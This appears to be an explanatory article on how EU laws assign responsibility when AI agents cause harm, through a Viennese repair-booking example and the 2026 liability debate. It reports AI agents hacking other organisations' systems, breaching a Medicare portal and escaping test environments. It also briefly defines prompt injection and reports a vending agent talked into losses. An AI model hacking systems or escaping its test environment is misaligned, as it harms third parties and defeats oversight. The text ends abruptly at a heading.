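# Which EU law applies when a general-purpose AI agent causes harm

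## AI agents, the firms behind them and the five laws

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions using software tools, with little human involvement. While a chatbot answers a question about a refund, an agent can look up the order, work out that the refund is due and pay it. Businesses in the European Union use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, process invoices and write software.

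When an AI agent causes harm, five bodies of EU law may apply at once: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the revised Product Liability Directive, the anti-discrimination directives and the Platform Work Directive. No single EU law determines who is responsible. Legislators wrote these laws at different times to address different problems, and only the AI Act has AI as its main subject.

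*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits that distinguish agents from other AI systems. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and orders them. It uses outside software, such as a database, a browser or a payment system. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one. It changes something in the world, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or moving money. It checks the results and adjusts its plan, perhaps by trying again or by passing the matter to a person. The paper treats the use of outside software as the critical difference from a bare language model. For questions of harm, the changes in the world matter at least as much, because an agent may act on a wrong answer before anybody reads it, while a wrong answer on a screen usually does damage only once somebody acts on it.

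"Agent" is not a legal category. The AI Act does not define the word, and the draft technical standards for implementing the Act do not use it as a category either. Nannini and colleagues say the legislature deliberately regulated AI systems whatever their architecture, so that it would not have to revise the definition each time the technology changed. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after its release, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. An agent meets every part of that test. The Act therefore applies to an agent even if a firm sells it as "workflow automation", and a firm takes on no extra duties by calling a simple chatbot an agent.

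According to the same analysis, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the kind of action it takes and whose rights that action affects. A customer-service agent and a recruitment agent may share most of their design, but the first brings fairly light transparency duties under the AI Act, while the second is a high-risk system, meaning an AI system whose intended use brings the Act's strictest duties. As of early 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's department for the Act, had issued no guidance on agents, so firms have had to work much of this out for themselves.

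### One agent, three firms

Suppose a company in Vienna arranges boiler repairs through an app and sends out self-employed heating engineers. It buys an agent from a software house to run the bookings. The software house rents the agent's language model over the internet from an AI company instead of training its own. The agent reads customers' messages, chooses an engineer, offers the job and tells the customer what to do until the engineer arrives.

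The AI company is the developer, which trains and supplies the general-purpose model (a model that can do many kinds of task). The software house is the integrator, which builds the model into an agent product or adapts an agent for a customer. The repair company is the deployer, which uses the agent in its own work.

If the agent tells a customer to relight a leaking boiler and the flame burns her, product liability law covers the injury. If it sends one customer's address and door code to another, the GDPR covers the disclosure. Anti-discrimination law applies if the agent steadily offers less work to engineers with foreign-sounding names, and the Platform Work Directive applies if it suspends an engineer's account after misreading a complaint. The AI Act applies to the agent in all four cases.

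Of the words developer, integrator and deployer, only "deployer" is a legal term, and only in the AI Act. The laws have their own names for the three firms, and the names depend on what each firm does in the particular case. The usual ones are these:

| Law | Developer | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Provider of an AI system | Deployer |
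| GDPR | Controller for its own training data; often a processor when it runs the model for others | Usually a processor | Usually the controller |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer of a component | Manufacturer of the product | No role for a mere user |
| Anti-discrimination directives | No named role | No named role | Employer, or supplier of goods or services |
| Platform Work Directive | No named role | No named role | Digital labour platform, if it organises work through an app |

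Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The model and the agent count as separate objects with different duties and often different providers. Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

One company can hold several of these roles. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer. Ordinary use does not make a customer a manufacturer. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. She puts no product on the market, though she is still liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules. This is a communications professional's personal reading, but it fits the directive, which treats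 a company or person as a manufacturer if they make a product or present it as their own. If the repair company starts selling the agent to other repair companies under its own brand, it faces liability without fault for injuries, but not for lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains.

### What each law is for

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The next covers high-risk uses, including sorting CVs, scoring people for credit and managing workers. The job-assigning agent in Vienna probably belongs in this second group. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product rules, enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, while the Commission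 enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

The GDPR protects people whose personal data an organisation collects, stores or uses. It has applied since May 2018, and of the five laws only the discrimination directives are older in their present form. It applies whether a clerk or an AI agent reads a customer's messages. Each member state has a data protection authority that investigates breaches and imposes fines, and individuals can also go to court.

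Product liability law compensates people harmed by a defective product, meaning one that lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Consumers have been able to make such claims since 1985 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*), and the 2024 directive updates the rules. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main changes. Software and AI now count as products, and a claim can cover psychological harm, property damage of any amount and the loss or corruption of data. Liability is strict, so compensation is owed even if no one was careless. No regulator enforces these claims, so the injured person has to sue.

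Anti-discrimination law is a set of directives, the main ones dating from 2000 to 2006. They protect people against unequal treatment on grounds such as sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Protection is widest at work and less complete for goods and services. Enforcement depends mostly on people bringing cases to court, sometimes with help from a national equality body.

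The Platform Work Directive of 2024 aims to improve working conditions for platform workers and protect the personal data of everyone who does platform work, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put the size of this group at about 43 million people in the EU, and describe companies that use algorithms to hire and dismiss workers, assign tasks and set pay. The directive includes a right to information about automated systems, access to human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Data protection authorities supervise the rules on automated systems, while labour authorities and courts deal with most of the rest.

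Other EU laws can also apply to an agent. Nannini and colleagues discuss several, including the Cyber Resilience Act, the Digital Services Act and the Data Act. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt specifically with compensation for harm from AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) records renewed calls for such a law.

### Fines, compensation and review

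Lawyers say that a law "applies" to a failure, and this can mean quite different things for the person harmed.

An authority may fine the firm or order it to change or withdraw the agent, which can protect future customers. The fine goes to the public purse, so the woman with the burn receives none of it. To get compensation, she must bring a claim herself, usually in a national court, with evidence of what happened and the harm it caused her. The suspended engineer may care more about getting the account back than about money. A review can help with that, because a person at the company or a judge looks at the decision again and can reverse it.

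The five laws differ greatly in how much they rely on each of these remedies. Authorities enforce the AI Act almost entirely. Product liability law provides only for compensation claims. The GDPR provides for fines, compensation and human review of certain automated decisions. Anti-discrimination law relies mainly on court claims, which can lead to compensation and, in some countries, an order to undo the decision. The Platform Work Directive places unusual emphasis on review. Several laws can therefore apply to the same event and the victim may still receive nothing.

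### Regulations and directives

The AI Act and the GDPR are regulations. An EU regulation is law in every member state from the day it applies, and a person can invoke the rights it grants against a private company in court without waiting for national legislation. The other three bodies of law consist of directives. A directive requires each member state to achieve a certain result by a deadline, and each state writes its own national rules to do so, a step lawyers call transposition.

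Until a member state transposes a directive into national law, an individual generally cannot rely on it against a private firm. In a leading case, Paola Faccini Dori signed up for an English course at Milan's central railway station and changed her mind a few days later. An EU directive provided for a right to cancel, but Italy had not transposed it. The Court of Justice held in 1994 that she could not rely on the directive against the seller. It reasoned that a directive binds states, and that the EU can impose immediate obligations on private parties only where it has the power to make regulations.

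Claimants have ways around this, but none is easy. A person can rely on a clear and unconditional provision of a directive against the state itself, including a public employer. National judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. Someone who loses out because a government missed its deadline for implementing a directive may also be able to sue that government for damages, under a principle the Court established in *Francovich* (1991). In discrimination cases, the Court has gone further and told national judges to disregard conflicting national rules even in disputes between private parties, because equal treatment is also a fundamental right in EU law.

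The discrimination directives became national law long ago. For the two newer directives, the difference between a directive and a regulation still causes problems in December 2026.

### The calendar in December 2026

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR applies |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first eight bans take effect |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
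| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Deadline for transposing the Platform Work Directive |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for transposing the Product Liability Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

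An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to the last two dates because the technical standards were running late. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. When Nannini and colleagues surveyed the standards in early 2026, only one of the main drafts, on quality management, had completed its public consultation, and the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. A recruitment agent sold today is a high-risk system by definition, but the strict duties that go with that status will not bind anyone for another year.

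All but four EU states missed the deadline to implement the Platform Work Directive, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, had counted only three, without Lithuania. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. The late states risk fines, but these do not help workers whose accounts a platform has closed.

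As of 5 December, the deadline for transposing the Product Liability Directive is four days away, and at least four states have their laws in place. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed the German law on 8 October and that it was published on 27 October. The true number may be higher, because Slovakia and the Netherlands were also heading for adoption in the autumn, but it is very unlikely that most of the 27 will be ready in time. Lithuania is the only state that appears on both lists of finished transpositions.

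The new rules cover only products that a firm places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. Agents already on the market by then remain, in principle, under the old rules. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which left a one-day gap. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), a correction in the EU's official journal, closed that gap.

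Austria may be late in transposing the new product liability directive. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky found that there was still no government bill by 4 December. If parliament has still not acted when the Viennese repair company takes on a newly released agent in January 2027, a customer injured because of the agent's bad advice about the boiler would have to sue the manufacturer under Austria's product liability act of 1988. It was disputed whether software is a product under that act, and a judge would have to interpret it in line with the new directive as far as its wording allows. The suspended engineer is in a similar position, since Austria is not among the four states that met the deadline for the platform work directive. The delays don't affect the customer whose door code went astray, because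 the GDPR already applies throughout the EU.

National laws will differ somewhat even where transposition is complete. The Product Liability Directive is a maximum-harmonisation measure, so states generally may not be stricter or more lenient than its text, but it leaves some choices open. One is whether to keep the development risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany keeps the defence and Finland's draft omits it. That choice could decide a case involving an agent, because makers of agents often cannot predict a particular failure. Other differences may be unlawful. Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording for when a court may presume a defect because the technology makes proof too difficult, and Reed Smith expects that judges may have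 to decide whether the directive permits it.

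## Four views on whether the present laws are enough

The delay in passing national laws is temporary, but people will still disagree about whether the five laws are enough after every member state has finished. That disagreement has intensified since AI companies disclosed in 2026 that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

The European Commission and much of the centre-right in the European Parliament think the present laws are enough and authorities now have to enforce them. Socialist and Green members want a new liability act because they expect victims to go uncompensated. Other critics complain that too many laws apply to the same firms. A group of AI governance researchers argues that the AI Act assumes that products and roles stay fixed, which isn't true of agents.

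### The laws are enough, but authorities must enforce them

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, is the most prominent defender of the existing rules. On 9 October 2026 she said they were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026). Jahangir reports that she repeated the point at an AI summit in Dublin the following week. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who had said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

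Their case rests on what the AI Act requires of developers. A firm that supplies one of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers, including loss of control of the model. The Commission told Soares that this duty applies from the start of the main training run until the firm retires the model. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce it by demanding information, examining a model, requiring the firm to reduce a risk and, in the end, taking the model off the EU market. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen announces that the Commission first used these powers later that month, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

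Others have made a similar case about compensation. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. In May 2025, the Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection recommended rejecting it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*, the committee thought that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive had made the proposal redundant. It also complained that the Commission had relied on hypothetical scenarios and had no market data. In a debate on the directive, a Liberal MEP said that many of the people she had consulted wanted the Commission to withdraw it because "there is no known case" that current law fails to cover (Agence Europe, *Directive on AI liability still a long way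 from achieving unanimity*).

That claim is strong, since a single counterexample would disprove it, and it is easy to misread. Every member state lets people sue over harm that somebody caused carelessly, so in one sense existing law covers almost everything. But a customer who can sue can still lose because she cannot show what went wrong inside the agent. Both statements also date from before the 2026 incidents.

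It is hard to judge whether Virkkunen is right about the AI Act, because enforcement has barely begun. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who was one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, agrees with her that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, but thinks it lacks the money, expertise and political backing to use them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that taking a model off the market may resolve little, since a developer can say that it has shut that model down and moved on to another. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act after an incident in May. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

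### Fines do not compensate victims

Benifei objects to relying on the present laws because a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed. He adds that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, especially when an AI system has made the decision by itself (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

CEPA's *Europe struggles to address AI liability* explains why proof is difficult. A claimant has to show what went wrong, that it breached a duty and that the breach caused the harm. But the companies hold the evidence, which includes logs, model documentation, training data choices and update records. Many people with valid claims therefore never sue, and others spend years in disputes over disclosure and expert witnesses. The article predicts that cheaper proof would matter most in cases of discrimination, damaged reputation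 and automated decisions, where the sums are usually low. The Viennese heating engineer whose account the agent suspended, for example, may have lost a few weeks' earnings, and an expert report on the agent could cost more than that.

Support for a liability act extends beyond the left. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who steered the proposed directive through the Parliament, called its withdrawal a "strategic mistake". In ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, he predicts a patchwork of 27 national systems that will suffocate European start-ups and benefit only big technology companies. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that he and Benifei wrote to the Commission in 2025 to ask it to revive an updated version of the directive.

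Kai Zenner, who works for Voss, answers the complaint about red tape in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*. He argues that a liability law applies only after harm has happened, so it does not oblige a company to design or build anything differently. Companies would probably need insurance, but he cites a Commission figure that 85 per cent of products and services sold in the EU already have it. His point about paperwork is fair, though the figure does not indicate what insurers would charge to cover an agent.

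People who want new liability rules disagree about what those rules should be. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, complained in 2022 that the proposed directive would still require consumers to prove fault. In *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, which is mainly about chatbots, the German Green MEP Lagodinsky argues for rules that place liability on people, whether developers, deployers or others, while taking account of the victim's own share of responsibility.

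*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, makes the most far-reaching proposal. It recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, the study concludes that neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal deals adequately with the risks of those systems. Under this scheme, a victim would know whom to sue and would not have to prove carelessness. However, the scheme covers only high-risk systems, so it would help a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI recruitment agent but not someone who lost money through an ordinary customer-service agent.

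### The debate of 22 October 2026

The two camps met in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026, when the Parliament debated global AI governance. Many speakers agreed on the official subject, cooperation with other countries, including the United States and China, but disagreed about liability within the EU. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were divided among themselves.

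Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists (S&D), called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. The S&D Group's statement on the debate, *S&Ds on AI governance*, begins with an OpenAI agent that breached the Australian government's Medicare data portal in June. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Nobody would call the charger innovative, she said, and its manufacturer would have to pay. She asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

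Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet". She argued that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones, and in her view Europe cannot shape the world's AI rules unless it also leads in building AI. Sergey Lagodinsky answered that agents were escaping from their test environments and getting better at hacking, which he saw as a reason for stronger safeguards. Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before sale, incident reporting and liability rules.

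Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive, but national governments in the Council had been very reluctant and nobody expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability.

The record only partly supports Síkela. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had wanted to continue work on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. But Parliament was divided over it. Its internal market committee had called the directive "premature and unnecessary". The Commission completed the withdrawal in October 2025, and two months later the legal affairs committee voted against challenging it in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

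Van Sparrentak's comparison with a charger is weaker than it sounds, because the new product liability rules already treat a defective agent that injures someone much like a faulty charger. The comparison is stronger for harm during testing, because product liability applies only if someone has put the product on the market or into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that manufacturers can also argue that a product left their control against their will. He wonders whether an AI company should escape liability just by saying it never wanted the accident, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent one.

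Kokalari's answer also has a weakness, since the AI Act is designed to prevent harm, not to compensate people for it. The omnibus she helped to negotiate has also postponed part of the Act. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Too many laws for the same firm

The problem for companies that build or use agents may be too much law. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this view in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*. They wrote the study for the European Parliament's industry committee, but its opinions are not the Parliament's. They find that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted and that most of the duties make sense in isolation. But when several laws apply to the same company for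 the same use of AI, the duties repeat one another, are inconsistent or leave the company unsure what to do. For example, the AI Act and the GDPR can each require an impact assessment for the same system, the first on fundamental rights and the second on data protection.

Graux and colleagues argue that this puts companies off using AI, delays new products and produces different results from one member state to the next. Small European firms may suffer more than multinationals, which mostly have their headquarters elsewhere and can afford lawyers. They also worry about the authorities, because the AI Office's work overlaps with that of data protection authorities and market surveillance bodies, and the office is part of the Commission, with no legal personality of its own.

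They first suggest that authorities issue joint guidance and accept each other's impact assessments. Lawmakers could then make small amendments to clarify roles and merge overlapping duties. They suggest reconsidering the whole structure of EU digital law only in the long term.

The committee had asked how the laws affect Europe's chances of building a competitive AI industry, so the study is mostly about burdens on business. It compares the AI Act with the GDPR and with laws on data, online platforms, cybersecurity and product certification, but leaves out product liability, discrimination and platform work. It is therefore good evidence of friction between the AI Act and the GDPR, but it cannot show that a person harmed by an agent has too many ways to claim.

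The Commission has made a similar argument in its drive to simplify EU law. In early 2025, von der Leyen defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules replacing 27 national ones, and in the same speech promised to make life easier for business. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* links that promise to the Commission's 2025 work programme, which dropped the liability proposal. The Digital Omnibus on AI followed on 19 November 2025. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that a twelve-hour negotiating session in late April 2026 ended without a deal, little more than three months before the high-risk duties were due to start. The Council gave the omnibus its final approval on 29 June.

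Postponing those duties gave firms more time but did not merge any of them with duties in other laws. A second package, on data, may do more to reduce the overlap. The Council agreed its position on that package on 21 October 2026, the day before the Strasbourg debate, and Agius Saliba has already attacked its plans to ease the use of personal data for training AI.

In their letter, Voss and Benifei used simplicity as an argument for the liability rules and asked the Commission to include them in the simplification package. Voss argued that one European rule would be simpler for a company than 27 national ones. He has a point, although a new directive would replace the 27 systems only where it harmonised them.

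### Fixed products, fixed roles and many hands

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a boundary around an AI system when it goes into use, that its risks stay much the same afterwards, and that each firm in the supply chain has a clearly separate role. These assumptions may hold for a program that scores loan applications, but they fit badly with an agent that picks its own steps, uses other companies' software and changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings.

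Their opening example is an office vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run as a small business in 2025. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees asked for, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to anyone who pressed for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at *The Wall Street Journal*. Models have become far more capable since then, so the losses reveal little about current ones. But an agent that passes its tests in one place can still fail in another because the people there treat it differently, and a check before sale would not catch this.

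The paper's argument about firms concerns the "many hands" problem, a term that the political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced in 1980 for decisions in government. When many people contribute to a result, it may be impossible to find one who knew and controlled enough to answer for it. The AI Act deals with this by requiring firms to pass information down the chain. The developer documents its model for the integrator, and the integrator of a high-risk system gives instructions to the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this disclosure does not solve the problem, because agents widen the gaps in what each firm knows. The developer cannot foresee every tool that others will connect to its model, and the integrator cannot see inside the model. The deployer can watch the agent at work but may not understand the model or the software around it.

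In the example of the leaking boiler in Vienna, the model may have tended to give confident advice, the software house may have forgotten to forbid instructions about gas, and the repair company may have loaded an old manual. Any one of these might have been harmless without the other two. Even if all three firms had handed over the documents they owed each other, the customer would still have burned her hand.

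This argument is strong on prevention but weaker on compensation, because product liability law already deals with the problem of many hands through joint and several liability. The victim can claim the whole sum from any one of the responsible firms, and that firm must then recover the others' shares. The customer with the burn therefore does not have to work out how much each firm contributed, as long as she can show that the agent was defective. She may have to do so for losses that product liability law does not cover.

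In a shorter article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Some of its requirements, including accuracy and human oversight, are hard to apply at all. Accuracy presupposes a right answer, and there may be none when an agent allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. For human oversight, high-risk systems need a stop button, but stopping an agent does not undo an order it has placed or a payment it has made.

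The article also finds gaps in the rules on who must prevent harm. Developers of the most powerful models must guard against misuse, but firms that build agents face only general cybersecurity duties, which do not mention prompt injection (planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions). When two agents cause harm by interacting and neither model's output is harmful alone, it is unclear whether either developer has any responsibility.

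Even so, Gardhouse and Oueslati do not ask for a new law. They want technical standards written with agents in mind, and guidance from the AI Office for developers. Virkkunen could accept both without changing her position. The longer paper is more pessimistic. It questions whether rules built around a single model or system will ever suit agents, and argues that regulators need ways to monitor agents and intervene while they are running, instead of only checking occasionally.

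### Views that fit together

The many-hands argument supports the call for a liability act. If nobody can tell which of three firms caused a failure, a victim who has to prove fault will probably lose. According to Table.Media's *AI liability*, a report by the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila, supported by the Mozilla foundation, concludes that the EU needs a robust liability regime because complex supply chains make it hard to assign responsibility. Bertolini's single responsible operator would be one way to provide it.

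Kokalari and the Commission both think that the laws overlap but are still sufficient. This position is somewhat awkward for the Commission, which tells critics that the AI Act only needs enforcing while postponing a large part of it. The Commission can reply that the duties on developers of powerful models, which matter most for runaway agents, started on time.

Other combinations are possible. Benifei trusts the AI Act's powers but also wants a liability act. Voss wants less complexity and more liability. The only incompatible claims are that current law covers every known case and that it leaves victims unpaid, and even these are compatible if "covers" means only that the victim may sue.

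### Where they disagree about the law

Part of the disagreement is about politics and money, and legal analysis will not settle that part. The rest concerns five questions about what the laws do.

- Does the AI Act reach a general-purpose agent? Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent is not necessarily one. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a separate doubt about models that escape during testing. Gori explains that the Act is product legislation, built around putting something on the market, and an escaped test model may never have got that far.
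- Who counts as the maker of the agent, or as the controller of the data it uses? The Commission's position works best if each law gives a clear answer. If one firm can be the maker under one law and a bystander under another, the many-hands argument gains force.
- Which losses does anyone have to pay for? ActuIA reports that the American bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The revised Product Liability Directive would not help a customer in that position.
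- Are the conflicts between the laws real? Filling in two similar assessments is a nuisance and an expense, but a company can do both. It would be more serious if obeying one law meant breaking another.
- Does double coverage punish a company twice? A victim would hardly call a fine and a compensation payment duplicates, but two fines from two authorities for the same conduct are harder to defend.

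## Whom the AI Act binds when an agent can be used for anything

Most duties in the AI Act depend on what an agent is for, which is hard to say when the seller advertises it for almost any office task. The model developer's duties are the main exception, since they apply regardless of what anyone builds with the model.

### The developer's duties

Articles 53 to 55 deal with general-purpose models. A developer that puts one on the EU market must write technical documentation, respect EU copyright law in training and publish a summary of the training data. It must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to firms that build on it. These duties apply wherever the developer has its headquarters, because the scope clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers inside and outside the EU.

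Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add other models to the group. Their developers must test the models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep the models secure. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office has confirmed that a model's autonomy and use of tools, which agents rely on, can be decisive when the Commission decides whether to add it.

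It is less clear what these duties require once other firms turn the model into agents. Developers must consider foreseeable uses of this kind, but Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to explain what that assessment must include. In the Viennese example, the AI company could easily foresee that somebody would use its model to answer customers' questions, but it is unclear whether the company had to consider gas boilers.

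The model's developer is responsible for the agent only if it also sells the agent, in which case the AI Office generally supervises both the model and the agent. The software house in Vienna is responsible for its agent. It has to obtain the developer's documentation and allow for the model's known weaknesses, and the Austrian authorities supervise it.

### Firms that modify a model

Integrators often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own examples. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, an integrator that does this becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The Commission's test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

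If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm's changes would have to take more than 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A software house that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand booking conversations uses a tiny fraction of that. Even a firm that exceeds that amount has duties only for its modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. For example, it might add a description of its new training data to the developer's documentation.

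The threshold is not binding, and Nannini and colleagues note that a court could adopt other criteria. They also report criticism that it covers both too much and too little. It can exclude a short round of training that strips out a model's safeguards, yet include a long one that may only improve the model's command of one language. It also leaves out the step that matters most for agents, which is connecting a model to tools. Access to a mailbox and a payment system can make a model far more dangerous without any further training.

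A firm that modifies a model purely for its own internal processes usually has none of the developer's duties. Under recital 97, in the Act's preamble, this exception does not apply if the process is essential to a service for outsiders, if it affects people's rights or if the model poses systemic risk. Schnurr finds these conditions vague. A back-office tool can gradually come to support a service for customers without the firm ever supplying the model to anyone.

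### What makes an agent high-risk

An agent can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product under EU safety legislation, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside inspection before sale. Many agents that suggest diagnoses to doctors would qualify this way. The second way, and the only one that matters for most office agents, is for its intended use to appear in Annex III, a list covering eight areas that include education, employment, policing and essential services such as credit.

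The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. An authority would therefore look first at these materials and only then at what the agent can do.

Small differences in use can determine whether the booking agent in Vienna is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and systems that decide whether to end a working relationship. If the agent chooses engineers by their customer ratings, or suspends their accounts, it is high-risk. If it only sends the nearest available engineer, it probably is not. The software house could sell the same program for both purposes.

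Having a person approve the agent's decisions does not take it out of the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exempting them. Article 6(3) does exempt a system in a listed area if the provider decides that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, and documents that assessment. Schnurr points out that a market surveillance authority can overrule the assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so it is little use to the seller of an agent that ranks job applicants.

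The most important text for general-purpose agents is a paragraph in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under this paragraph, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. An agent whose provider says it can do anything is therefore high-risk by default. This is much stricter than the usual summary of the Act, in which a general-purpose agent is high-risk only if somebody uses it for a high-risk purpose.

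Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the draft of 19 May 2026 also covers agentic systems. Under the draft, a firm cannot escape high-risk status by dividing one workflow among several agents. Consultation closed on 23 June, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes from one firm to another. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office, in its published answers to common questions, describes its thinking on agents in general as "only preliminary".

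### Agents that are not high-risk

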